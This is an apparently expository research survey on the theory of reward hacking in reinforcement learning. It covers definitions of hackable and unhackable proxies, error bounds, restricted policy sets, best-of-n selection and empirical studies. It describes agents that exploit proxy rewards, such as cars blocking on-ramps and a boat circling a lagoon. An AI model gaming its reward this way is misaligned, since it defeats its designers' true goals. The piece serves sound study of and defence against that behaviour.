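The number 12 depends only on the geometry of the visit counts. *Sweeps, polytopes, oriented matroids, and allowable graphs of permutations* (Padrol and Philippe, 2021) studies the orders in which a straight line meets a set of points as it sweeps across the plane. A reward orders policies in the same way, because its lines of equal return sweep across the visit counts from the worst policy to the best. As the sweep direction turns through 180 degrees, each pair of points changes order exactly once. Four points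 have six pairs, so there are at most six changes in a half-turn and 12 in a full turn. The kite reaches this maximum because no two of its sides and diagonals are parallel. If two were parallel, the corresponding pairs would change order at the same moment, giving fewer orderings.

More dimensions allow more orderings. Four points that don't lie in one plane can be ranked in any order, so a bandit with four arms can produce all 24 orderings.

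Padrol and Philippe also describe how orderings with ties fit together. The sweep directions that produce a given ordering form a cone, and merging neighbouring groups corresponds to moving to the edge of the cone. In the two-state environment, the cones are 12 wedges, the 12 rays between them and the central point, which corresponds to the trivial ordering. A wedge has two rays on its boundary, and a ray has only the centre. The same picture explains the corrected Theorem 3 in any number of dimensions. A reward's cone has D − z dimensions, and its boundary contains more than the centre exactly when D − z is at least 2.

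### Flattening the cube

The cleaning robot's eight deterministic policies are the corners of a cube, with one direction for each room. Suppose the owner decides that the attic doesn't matter as long as the other two rooms are clean. The return is the sum of the room values, so a reward that ties cleaning all three rooms with cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen must give the attic a value of 0. That reward also ties the other three pairs of policies that differ only in the attic, including cleaning only the attic and cleaning nothing. Skalse and colleagues describe this as flattening the cube into a square. The cube's four edges in the attic direction are parallel, so the four ties impose a single equation and add only 1 to z.

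Flattening the cube does not always produce a simplification. With true reward (3, 2, 1.5), setting the kitchen's value to 0 gives the hackable proxy (3, 2, 0). The true reward ranks the kitchen below the bedroom, the bedroom below the attic, and the attic below the bedroom and kitchen together. An unhackable proxy must not reverse any of these preferences, so its room values have to satisfy

kitchen ≤ bedroom ≤ attic ≤ bedroom + kitchen

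These inequalities are also sufficient, because every other preference between two sets of rooms follows from them. If the designer sets the kitchen's value to 0, the inequalities require the attic and the bedroom to have equal values. The proxy (1, 1, 0) is therefore a simplification, even though it ignores more detail than (3, 2, 0), which is hackable.

The inequalities give all the safe proxies for this owner that are sums of room values. Three of them are as simple as possible without being trivial:

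- (1, 1, 1) counts the clean rooms.
- (1, 1, 0) ignores the kitchen and counts the other two rooms.
- (2, 1, 1) counts the attic double.

Every other non-trivial safe proxy orders the policies the same way as some weighted sum of these three with non-negative weights. If all three weights are positive, the proxy is equivalent to the true reward, which equals 0.5 × (1, 1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (2, 1, 1). If one or two weights are zero, the proxy is a simplification. So when the true reward is known, a short list of inequalities determines what a proxy can omit.

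An owner who values all three rooms equally has no such choice. A simplification of (1, 1, 1) must keep the three rooms tied, so any candidate gives them equal values and is either equivalent to (1, 1, 1) or trivial. The test gives the same answer with lists of clean rooms in place of visit counts, because D is 3 and the ties have two independent directions.

A proxy that isn't a sum of room values can still simplify this reward. One example gives 1 for each clean room, up to a maximum of 2. It ties cleaning two rooms with cleaning all three and leaves every other comparison unchanged. Allowing such proxies means treating the problem as a bandit with eight arms, one for each set of rooms, which raises D to 7 but z only to 4. Simplification was impossible earlier because proxies had to be sums of room values, not because of the owner's preferences.

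## The case that the definition is too strict

Besides limiting the policy set, another way around Theorem 1 is to change the definition of hackability. Skalse and colleagues admit that theirs is "arguably too strict", and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call it "clearly too restrictive" in *Correlated Proxies*. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to weigh arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic laws and much else. Nobody can expect such a reward to rank every pair of driving policies correctly.

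### Inversions that training may never meet

A single inversion anywhere in the policy set makes a pair of rewards hackable, even if no training run would ever visit the two policies. For the cleaning robot that never acts at random, with true reward (1, 1, 1) and proxy (1, 0, 0), the only inversion is between cleaning just the attic and cleaning just the bedroom and kitchen. A robot that starts out cleaning nothing can raise its proxy return only by adding the attic, which raises its true return from 0 to at least 1. Raising the proxy return lowers the true return only if the robot starts out cleaning just the bedroom and kitchen and drops both when it adds the attic, and dropping them does nothing to raise the proxy return.

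Skalse and colleagues deliberately count such inversions because the path of training is unpredictable. The robot might drop the two rooms by accident, and training would keep the change because the proxy return would still rise.

This reply justifies the definition as a guarantee. It doesn't show that the label "hackable" predicts that hacking will occur, and Skalse and colleagues don't claim that it does. Unhackability is sufficient for safety, but the theorems don't show that it is necessary.

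Skalse and colleagues think the main problem with the definition is its symmetry. Suppose an agent learns to wash dishes, and its designer also cares about the climate. Solving climate change would earn a lower proxy return than washing dishes but a much higher true return, so the two behaviours form an inversion. This inversion would cause harm only if the agent first solved climate change and then gave that up to wash dishes. Solving climate change is so complex that the agent is very unlikely to discover how to do it while learning to wash dishes.

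The definition can't leave out behaviours with low proxy return and high true return, because every inversion contains one. Some of them are also dangerous. If such a behaviour is simple, the agent may find it early in training. The designer sees good results and comes to trust the proxy, but the true return then falls as optimisation continues. So the direction of the disagreement matters less than the order in which the agent finds the two policies in an inversion, and the definition doesn't take that order into account.

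### Degrees of disagreement

The definition also treats a negligible inversion the same as a disastrous one. Consider a three-armed bandit with true reward (1, 2, 3) and two proxies, (1, 1.999, 3) and (3, 2, 1). Both proxies are hackable over all stochastic policies. With the first, the worst case is roughly a switch from arm 2 to a policy that picks arm 1 with probability 0.50025 and arm 3 otherwise, which raises the proxy return by 0.0005 and lowers the true return by 0.0005. With the second, the agent picks arm 1 and gets a true return of 1 instead of a possible 3. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* concedes the same point about its own definition and says that small, rare inversions are unlikely to matter for safety in practice.

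The definition gives the same answer whatever units the designer uses for the proxy, such as points or thousands of points. Any version that tolerated small inversions would lose this advantage.

A related complaint is that the label can't rank proxies. Over all stochastic policies, nearly every pair of rewards is hackable, while a constant proxy, which teaches the agent nothing, counts as unhackable. Laidlaw and colleagues want a definition that separates reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the true one. If the proxy is the true reward with its sign reversed, they argue, the agent's failure is hardly reward hacking, because the reward was never a proxy. Under the strict definition, that reward and (1, 1.999, 3) are both simply hackable.

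The complaint about the label "hackable" is right, but Theorem 1 still limits what any proxy can guarantee. Ranking imperfect proxies is a separate problem, and Skalse later developed tools for it.

One such tool is the angle between rewards, used by Karwowski and colleagues. They first project each reward onto the directions in which policies' visit counts can differ, which removes everything that doesn't affect the order of policies. Rewards at an angle of 0 degrees are equivalent, and at 180 degrees one reverses the other. In the two-state environment with true reward (0, 1.5, 2, 1.5), the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) is at 18 degrees, and the reward that gives 1 for staying in the same state and 0 for switching is at 138 degrees. Both are hackable with the true reward, but a designer should prefer the first because its angle is smaller. A constant reward projects to zero and has no angle, so it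 no longer counts as safe.

The angle belongs to a family of measures called STARC metrics. If a move from one policy to another doesn't lower the proxy return, the loss in true return is at most proportional to the distance between the rewards. *STARC* (2023) shows that the metrics also give a lower bound on worst-case regret, so two rewards order policies similarly if and only if the distance between them is small. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* explains that without the lower bound, two rewards could be far apart by the metric even though using one in place of the other would do little harm. These are still worst-case bounds over all policies, so they address the complaint about degree but not the one about unvisited policies.

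### Whether the result is good or bad

Marklund and colleagues object that hackability doesn't tell a designer whether the agent's final policy is beneficial, detrimental or catastrophic. The proxy (1, 0, 0) is hackable, but it still led the cleaning robot to clean at least the attic. The negative of the true reward is also hackable, and an agent that fully optimises it ends up with the worst policy available.

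For hackable pairs, there is no good standard for judging the trained policy's true return. For unhackable pairs, the starting policy provides a partial one, because training that raises the proxy return cannot push the true return below its starting level. The designer doesn't have to put a number on the starting policy's true return, but the guarantee is worth little if that policy is bad.

### Ignoring small inversions

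Researchers have proposed several weaker definitions, each with a drawback. The simplest ignores inversions smaller than some margin ε. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a pair of policies only if their true returns differ by more than ε. For world models, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* requires the first policy to be better by more than ε under one model and the second to be better by more than ε under the other.

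The two versions can disagree, as they do at ε = 0.5 in the two-state environment with true reward (0, 1.5, 2, 1.5) and proxy (0, 3, 2, 1), where the pair of rewards passes the two-sided test and fails the one-sided test. The largest inversion in the two-sided sense starts at policy 11 and moves to a policy that leaves state 0 with probability 0.52 and always leaves state 1. The proxy return rises from 3 to 3.46 and the true return falls from 3 to 2.54, so each changes by 0.46. If the agent instead leaves state 0 with a probability just above 0.4, the proxy return barely rises, but the true return falls to about 2.25, a loss of about 0.75.

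The two-sided version also has a loophole when applied to rewards. In the bandit with true reward (1, 2, 3), the proxy (−0.001, −0.002, −0.003) reverses every preference. But no two policies differ by more than 0.002 in proxy return, so the pair passes with ε = 0.01. World models don't have this problem, because both returns come from the same reward and share its units. For rewards, the designer has to put the true and proxy rewards on a common scale or apply the margin only to the true return.

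A margin makes a positive result possible. Let J₁ be the proxy return and J₂ the true return, and suppose that they differ by at most B on every policy in the set. If π and π′ form an inversion, with π′ better by the proxy and π better by the true reward, the two gaps add up to

[J₁(π′) − J₁(π)] + [J₂(π) − J₂(π′)] = [J₁(π′) − J₂(π′)] + [J₂(π) − J₁(π)] ≤ 2B

The right-hand side regroups the four terms so that each bracket compares the two returns of a single policy. Each bracket is at most B, so the two gaps sum to at most 2B and can't both exceed B. Since the proxy gap is positive, the true loss is less than 2B. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses this argument for transition models, and the same argument works for rewards.

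The next step is to find B. The difference between the returns is linear in the visit counts:

J₁(π) − J₂(π) = Σ_{s,a} F(s, a) · [R₁(s, a) − R₂(s, a)]

The discounted visit counts are never negative and add up to 1/(1 − γ). So if the two rewards differ by at most d for every state-action pair, then B, the largest gap between a policy's proxy and true returns, is at most d/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, B is at most 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100. When a change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, the rise and the fall can't both exceed 1 point, and the true return falls by less than 2 points.

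This bound can't be improved in general. Suppose an environment has one state and two actions with true rewards of 0.505 and 0.495, and the proxy swaps them, so the two reward functions differ by at most 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the two deterministic policies have returns of 50.5 and 49.5 under the true reward, and 49.5 and 50.5 under the proxy. The gap between the policies is therefore exactly 1 under each reward.

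In that example the agent also ends up with the worst policy available. Returns could in principle cover the whole 100-point scale, but the policies in a given environment may cover far less of it. An inversion of 1 point is negligible if policies range from 10 to 90, but if they range only from 49.5 to 50.5, it is the entire difference between the best policy and the worst.

The bound is often too pessimistic. For the two rewards in the two-state environment, d is 1.5 and γ is 0.5, so B = 3, which is more than the whole range of true returns (2.5). A sharper bound is half the spread of J₁ − J₂ over all policies. Here the difference runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so no inversion exceeds 1 on both sides, and the actual maximum is 0.46. The sharper bound can also show that rewards that look different are equivalent. The rewards (0, 3, 2, 1) and (0, 4, 0, 0) differ by as much as 2 in one entry, but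 their returns differ by exactly 1 on every policy, so the spread is zero and there are no inversions.

### Close everywhere, not on average

The bound depends on the largest difference between the rewards. Suppose an environment has 10,000 state-action pairs, and the proxy matches the true reward on all but one, where it gives 1 instead of 0. The average error is 0.0001. But if the agent can stay at that one pair, it can collect a proxy return of up to 100 with γ = 0.99 while its true return is 0, so B is 100 and the guarantee is vacuous.

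A proxy that is accurate on average over the data from one policy gives roughly the right return for that policy, because J₁ − J₂ is an average of the reward differences, weighted by where the policy spends its time. Training then produces a different policy, which tends to spend much of its time where the proxy overestimates the reward.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a limit on average error can guarantee little. They consider a finite set of world states to which humans assign values between 0 and 1. Training ensures that the agent's values differ from the human ones on at most a fraction β of the states, and the agent then concentrates on the states it values most. They call the agent's values catastrophic if this drives human value down to its minimum, however the agent optimises and whatever state the world starts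 in. If the human values aren't all equal and no state is worth exactly 1, catastrophic values can satisfy the limit whenever β allows a single error, because giving the worst state a value of 1 makes the agent value it above all others.

One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Humans value its four possible states at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. The agent assigns the same values to the first three states but gives the crash a value of 1, so it chooses the crash despite being right about three of the four states. With a million states, it could be right about 999,999 of them and still choose the crash.

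The test is easier to pass when humans value some states at exactly 1. If there are k of these perfect states and human values take at least three levels, the agent's values can be catastrophic only if it is wrong about at least k + 1 states, because it has to undervalue every perfect state and overvalue the worst one. With 1,000 perfect states in a million, that minimum is an error rate of about 0.1 percent, so the test is still demanding. The setting is simpler than a Markov decision process because the agent picks world states directly, like the arms of a bandit. But it shows why a margin on returns requires a margin on the reward in every state the agent can reach.

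Real proxies rarely meet this condition. Laidlaw and colleagues reject definitions that assume a bounded difference between the rewards, because in many realistic cases of reward hacking the two differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars influence traffic near a motorway. The true reward is based on total commute time and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated in ordinary driving. The trained cars learn to block the on-ramps, which keeps the motorway fast but leaves other drivers waiting indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever create this situation. The ε version's guarantee applies only where the proxy is already accurate everywhere, so it leaves out many of the cases that led people to study reward hacking.

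### The safe horizon for world models

Errors in a world model allow a similar guarantee, but it runs out much sooner. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* measures the error by δ, the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions for any state and action. This is the most by which they can disagree about the probability of any set of next states. The paper writes h for the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is the discounted number of steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, a known result called the simulation lemma, in its tightest form, gives

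B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

By the same argument as for rewards, no inversion exceeds B on both sides. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon, the longest horizon at which the guarantee holds:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11. With the same ε, a reward error of d = 0.01 allows a horizon of ε/d = 100. The table shows B for each kind of error when the error is 0.01.

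| Effective horizon | Highest possible return | B for a reward error of 0.01 | B for a model error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 909 |

A reward error contributes at most d each time the agent encounters it, so the total grows in proportion to the horizon. A wrong prediction can happen at any step and put the agent in the wrong state for all the remaining steps, so for small errors B grows with the square of the horizon. The paper therefore gives the rule of thumb that a horizon below √(ε/δ) is safe, which gives 10 in this example instead of the exact 11. To keep B at 1 with a horizon of 100, the model error would have to be about 0.0001.

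The safe horizon is also tight. In the paper's example, the agent earns 1 per step while it is in state 0, and state 1 is a trap. One action keeps it in state 0, and the other sends it to the trap with probability δ. The two models assign these effects to opposite actions, so they rank the two policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of exactly B.

Both guarantees hold for every policy set, including the large ones that Theorem 1 covers. However, they allow some loss and require the designer to bound the errors for every state and action.

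### Weighting inversions by the chance of meeting them

Skalse and colleagues also suggest a probabilistic version, which would count the pairs of policies that the proxy misorders, or weight each pair by the chance that training reaches the two policies in the harmful order. This would resolve the climate example, because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

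The angle between two rewards can give a rough idea of such a count. If the difference between the visit counts of two randomly drawn policies is equally likely to point in any direction, the chance that the policies form an inversion is the angle divided by 180 degrees. For the two proxies in the two-state environment, at 18 and 138 degrees, that is about 10 percent and 77 percent.

Training doesn't draw policies at random, however, so a realistic weighting needs a model of the path that optimisation takes. The strict definition exists because nobody has a reliable model of this kind. If the model is wrong, training may find an inversion that was given a tiny weight. Karwowski and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the training method. Their normalised drop height rescales returns to run from 0 to 1, then measures how far the true return at full optimisation lies below its peak during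 optimisation. It describes a given method in a given environment, and a different method may take a different path.

### A reference policy or a floor

Laidlaw and colleagues use only one comparison, against a chosen reference policy such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and it is hackable if an optimal policy for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Marklund and colleagues object that the reference policy can be chosen freely, so a policy that falls below it need not be bad in any absolute sense. They also object that a single reference point can't distinguish a policy that falls just short from one that falls far short.

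Marklund and colleagues prefer a floor on the true return, and they use two reference values to build a scale. One is the baseline value, the return if nobody deploys the agent. The other is the orthogonal value, the return of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, it is the course of events with the simplest possible description among those that are independent of the true reward. In the video game Minecraft, for example, it might be a world of randomly placed blocks where the player had been building a city. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

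V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

In their worked example, a person gradually moves towards a desirable spot on a 48 by 48 grid. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a true return of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. They reject the worst possible return as a reference because only a malicious agent would aim for it, and they are concerned with agents that do damage as a side effect of pursuing another goal. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline.

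Cross and colleagues also use the term η-catastrophic, but their η is the floor itself, a level of human value that the designer picks regardless of what would happen without the agent.

A floor on true return addresses the complaint that hackability doesn't separate good results from bad ones, but it gives no protection above the floor. An agent can go from an excellent policy to one just above the floor, with its proxy return rising throughout, and still pass. The designer also needs the true return on an absolute scale, whereas the original definition uses only the order it gives policies. And the floor of Marklund and colleagues applies to an average over everything the designer is unsure of before deployment, so it can be used to assess a way of building agents but doesn't guarantee that a particular finished policy is above the floor.

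Lowering the standard in this way doesn't make every reasonable proxy safe either. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), notes that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, but shows that a proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward to keep a very capable agent above a safety threshold. That minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer has to list before one turns out to be attainable. The researchers consider this amount impractically large for complex environments. The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing about one reveals nothing about similar ones. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes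 and none between groups.

The same paper has a more hopeful theorem about agents with limited capabilities. It models the limit as a penalty for moving away from policies that someone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the true reward. However little information the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some strength of penalty with which the agent does better than the best of those uninformed policies. The theorem assumes only that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that there is some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in how well they actually do. It proves only that such a proxy exists, so a designer with a particular proxy still has to find out whether it works and how strong the penalty should be.

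## Which policies a guarantee has to cover

A designer who wants to keep the strict definition can still argue that training will never produce most policies, so a guarantee need not cover them. This argument doesn't help if the remaining set contains an open set, because Theorem 1 then applies in full, however small the set is. Otherwise the theorem doesn't apply, and whether the argument helps depends on the particular policies.

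### Near-optimal and near-deterministic policies

A good learning algorithm is unlikely to settle on a policy that scores badly on the proxy, so the designer might consider only policies whose proxy return is within ε of the best, for some positive ε. Many algorithms also favour one action in each state and explore only occasionally, so the designer might instead consider only policies that, in every state, give some action a probability of at least δ, for some δ below 1. Corollary 2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that under either restriction, two non-trivial rewards are still unhackable only if they are equivalent.

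The proof constructs an open ball of policies in each set. The centre of the ball is a policy that follows a deterministic policy with probability 1 − η in every state and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. Every action then has a positive probability, as the centre of a ball requires, and the favoured action has probability 1 − η + η/|A|. If η is smaller than 1 − δ, this probability is above δ, and it stays above δ for all policies close enough to the centre, which form the ball. The printed proof mistakenly requires η to be between δ and 1. With two actions, δ = 0.9 and η = 0.95, the favoured action would have a probability of only 0.525.

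For the near-optimal set, we can start from a deterministic policy that is optimal for the proxy and mix in randomness in the same way. Return changes continuously with the action probabilities, so if η is small enough, the mixed policy and all policies close to it have a proxy return less than ε below the optimum.

In the two-state environment with δ = 0.9, the near-deterministic policies fill four small squares at the corners of the policy square, 4 percent of its area. With the earlier true reward (0, 1.5, 2, 1.5) and proxy (0, 3, 2, 1), policy 01, which never leaves its starting state, has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1.5. A policy that leaves state 0 with probability 0.01 and state 1 with probability 0.1 has a proxy return of 1.04 and a true return of 1.44. The two policies are in the same small square, and they form an inversion because the second has a higher proxy return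 but a lower true return.

The best proxy return is 5, and the policies within 0.5 of it fill a triangle that covers 2.3 percent of the kite of visit counts. One of these policies always leaves state 0 and leaves state 1 with probability 2/3, which gives a proxy return of 4.5 and a true return of 3.375. Another leaves state 0 with probability 0.85 and always leaves state 1, which gives a proxy return of 4.58 and a true return of 3.24. The second policy has a higher proxy return but a lower true return, so this pair is also an inversion.

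The restriction doesn't allow any more proxies. If two rewards order the policies in a ball the same way, their lines of equal return are parallel and their returns increase in the same direction, so they order all policies the same way. A proxy that is unhackable on that 2.3 percent of the kite must therefore be either trivial or equivalent to the true reward on the whole kite.

The restriction limits the damage in this example only because both rewards have the same best policy, 10. Every policy in the triangle has a true return between 3.19 and 3.5. In the boat race, the policies with the highest proxy returns circle in the lagoon instead of finishing the race.

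### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another approach is to keep training near a policy that people already trust. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual method for language models. The designer trains the proxy on samples from an initial policy, then adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the current policy and the initial one, which measures how much their probability distributions differ. The penalty is meant to keep the policy where the proxy is accurate. The paper argues that it also limits how much the policy can learn, and proposes steering updates towards regions where the proxy is accurate instead.

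Skalse's summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, notes that the impossibility result also covers the policies sufficiently close to a given base policy, so considering only those policies does not make a proxy unhackable. If the base policy gives every action a positive probability, the policies near it form a ball. If it doesn't, mixing in a little randomness gives a nearby policy that is the centre of such a ball. The two policies in the earlier inversion, p = 0.51, q = 0.45 and p = 0.49, q = 0.55, are both within 0.05 of the policy that picks each action with probability one half.

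What closeness does provide is a limit on the loss. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in every state the new policy's action probabilities differ from the base policy's by at most d in total variation. One can then pair the runs of the two policies so that they separate at each step with probability at most d. They still coincide after the action at step t with probability at least (1 − d)^(t+1), and once they separate, they differ by at most 1 per step. The gap in return is therefore at most

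1/(1 − γ) − (1 − d)/(1 − γ(1 − d))

With γ = 0.99, returns lie between 0 and 100. The limit is 9.1 when d is 0.001 and 50.3 when d is 0.01. A policy that differs from a trusted one in 1 percent of its choices can lose half of the possible return, because one different choice may affect every later step.

### Infinite sets without volume

Banning an action, unlike making it rare, leaves a set with no volume. If the agent can never leave state 1, its policies lie on the edge of the kite between 01 and 11. On that edge the true return is 1.5 + 3x and the proxy return is 1 + 4x, where x is the count for leaving state 0. Both rise with x, so the two rewards are equivalent there, although they are hackable over the whole kite. The same KL penalty can act as a ban, because if the base policy gives an action zero probability, the divergence is infinite for any policy that takes that action in a state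 where the penalty applies.

Banning any one of the four state-action pairs makes these two rewards unhackable. The remaining policies lie on an edge whose end points are deterministic policies. An inversion on that edge is possible only if the two rewards order its end points oppositely, and they order no two deterministic policies oppositely.

Banning actions helps less in larger environments. The visit counts of the remaining policies still fill a convex solid, though one with fewer dimensions, and the hyperplane proof of Theorem 1 works inside it. An unhackable proxy must therefore still be trivial or equivalent to the true reward on those policies, but the designer can give the banned actions any reward.

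Other policy sets have gaps or corners. Skalse and colleagues give two examples built from three deterministic policies, A, B and C. The true reward ranks A above B and B above C, while the proxy ranks A first and ties B and C. In a three-armed bandit, the true returns could be 3, 2 and 1, and the proxy returns 3, 2 and 2.

One policy set contains A and every mixture of B and C. All the mixtures have a proxy return of 2 and true returns between 1 and 2. Policy A is better than all of them under both rewards, so the proxy is a simplification of the true reward, even though the set is infinite.

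The paper prints the same formula for the other set, but its figure fits the set of mixtures of A with either B or C. In that set, Y, a mixture of 10 percent A and 90 percent B, has a return of 2.1 under both rewards. X, half A and half C, has a true return of 2 and a proxy return of 2.5. Moving from Y to X raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

The proxy can be a simplification even when A is connected to the other policies. Suppose the set contains the mixtures of A with B and of B with C, which form a connected path from A to C. The proxy is still a simplification, because every policy with a proxy return above 2 is a mixture of A and B, with a true return above 2. It stops being one when the agent can mix A directly with C, because a bad policy that is mostly C with a small share of A then has a higher proxy return than B. Skalse and colleagues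 say their account of infinite sets remains incomplete.

### Policies with few parameters

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network produces the action probabilities, and training adjusts its parameters. An open set of policies varies in |S|(|A| − 1) independent directions. With a million states and five actions, that is four million directions, too many for a network with 100,000 parameters to cover. For a language model, each possible text so far is a state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens, far more than any model has parameters. The policies such a model can represent therefore have no volume in the full policy space, so Theorem 1 doesn't establish whether proxies for it are hackable.

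A proxy may be unhackable only because the policy network has too few parameters to exploit it, so the same proxy may be hackable for a larger network. Suppose a robot washes or vacuums floors, half of them tiled and half carpeted. Vacuuming is always worth 1.5. Washing is truly worth 3 on tiles and 1 on carpet, but the proxy swaps these two values. If the robot's policy can't depend on the type of floor, washing is worth 2 on average under both rewards, so the rewards are equivalent. If the robot can tell floors apart, it can wash only the carpets and vacuum the tiles. Compared with washing everything, this raises its proxy return per floor from 2 to 2.25 and lowers its true return from 2 to 1.25.

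Even with one parameter, two rewards may agree on part of a family and disagree on the rest. In the two-state environment, let the agent take action 1 with probability p in both states. It then leaves state 0 with probability p and state 1 with probability 1 − p, which gives these visit counts for switching:

F(0,1) = p(3 − 2p)/2

F(1,0) = (1 − p)(1 + 2p)/2

With the true reward (0, 1.5, 2, 1.5) and the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1), the returns are

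true return = 1 + 4p − 2p²

proxy return = 1 + 6p − 4p²

| p | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2.875 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |

Both returns rise with p until p = 0.75, after which the proxy return falls while the true return keeps rising. An agent that starts below 0.75 and follows the proxy increases both returns, but it stops at p = 0.75, where the true return is 2.875 instead of the maximum of 3. An agent that starts at p = 1 and follows the proxy also ends at p = 0.75, so its true return falls from 3 to 2.875. Two different policies in the family form an inversion exactly when their values of p add up to more than 1.5. If the designer can keep p at or below 0.75, the rewards are equivalent on the remaining policies.

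*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* plots similar one-parameter families for pairs of transition models. For one pair, the two returns change in opposite directions only while the parameter is below about 0.3, and for another they do so over the whole range.

The first half of that paper's gradient proof still works with more parameters, because it only requires the returns to vary smoothly. If there is no inversion, the gradients of the two returns must point in the same direction wherever neither is zero. With one parameter, this only means that their signs match, but with thousands it is a very demanding condition. The exceptions are when the proxy is equivalent or the network can't represent the differences that matter, as with the robot that can't tell floors apart. The rest of the proof, which extends agreement from a small region to all policies, doesn't carry over to such families.

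Selection methods for language models are a practical one-parameter case. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that as n grows, the expected true reward either always moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The proof assumes that the proxy scores of the original model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which a designer can approximate by rescaling the scores.

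Suppose a response's true reward equals its proxy score up to 0.9, but responses that score higher exploit flaws in the scoring program and have a true reward of 0. The expected proxy score rises from 0.5 for a single response to 0.75 for n = 3 and 0.875 for n = 7, while the expected true reward rises from 0.405 to 0.492 and then falls to 0.377.

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four patterns in the true reward as n grows: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. Because a larger n always raises the expected proxy score, the rewards are unhackable relative to the family only under steady improvement. If the true reward rises and then starts to fall, it can't recover, so there is a single best n. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for it using both proxy and true scores.

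*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) trains a planning system with three roles, Actor, Judge and Editor, and analyses how much a small parameter step could exploit the gap between the Actor's objective and the true correctness of its plans. If the gradient of this gap points in a random direction, as the proof assumes, the largest gain from a step of fixed length grows with the square root of the number of directions the step can use. Sharing parameters between roles reduces that number if steps have to leave the Judge and Editor unaffected, because the proof also assumes that every direction in the shared part affects at least one of them. The result covers only the size of the gain from small steps, and it depends on how well real gradients fit the random model.

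### A set of two policies

To be of practical use, a guarantee has to cover at least a trained policy and the reference policy it might replace. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved a guarantee for their corrected proxies that covers only these two. They measure a run by its regret, the discounted sum of how far each action falls short of the best one available.

The trained policy is optimal for the corrected proxy, so every run it produces has zero regret under that proxy, and no run of the reference policy has less. The preferences reflect true regret and are assumed to cover every pair of runs without error. The corrected proxy matches all of them, so no run of the trained policy has more true regret than any run of the reference policy. Averaging over runs shows that the trained policy's true return is at least as high as the reference policy's.

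The intermediate step is much stronger than the conclusion, because it means the trained policy's worst run is at least as good as the reference policy's best run. If the reference policy gives every action some probability, one of its possible runs contains no mistakes, so the trained policy must be optimal under the true reward as well. In that case the assumptions require so many comparisons that they almost solve the problem by themselves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the regret assumption strong for whole runs, and they based their simulated preferences on total reward instead.

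The guarantee is weaker when the reference policy is deterministic. For example, a bandit might have four arms with true rewards (1, 4, 2, 3) and proxy rewards (4, 1, 2, 3), and a reference policy that chooses arm 3. Training first picks arm 1. People prefer arm 3, so the correction lowers the proxy reward of arm 1 to, say, 1.5. Training then picks arm 4, which people prefer to arm 3, so the proxy needs no further correction. The final policy has a true return of 3, compared with 2 for the reference policy and 4 for arm 2. The corrected proxy is unhackable relative to arms 3 and 4, but it is hackable when arm 2 is included, because switching from arm 2 to arm 4 raises the proxy return from 1 to 3 and lowers the true return from 4 to 3. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a similar case in which their method beats the reference policy without finding the best one.

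The guarantee therefore covers only the decision to replace the reference policy with this particular trained policy. After the decline in the insulin simulation, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training any new policy on a corrected proxy for the same number of steps used during the correction.

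## How often hackable proxies do harm

A hackable pair of rewards is hacked only if optimisation actually goes through an inversion. The theorems cover only whether inversions exist, and Skalse and colleagues leave the frequency and severity of hacking to experiments.

### Nine proxies built by hand

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine proxies for simulations of traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They made the agents more capable in four ways: larger networks (by two to four orders of magnitude), finer control over actions, less noisy observations and longer training. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. In four of these cases, the true reward dropped abruptly. Agents could hack a proxy even when it was positively correlated with the true reward.

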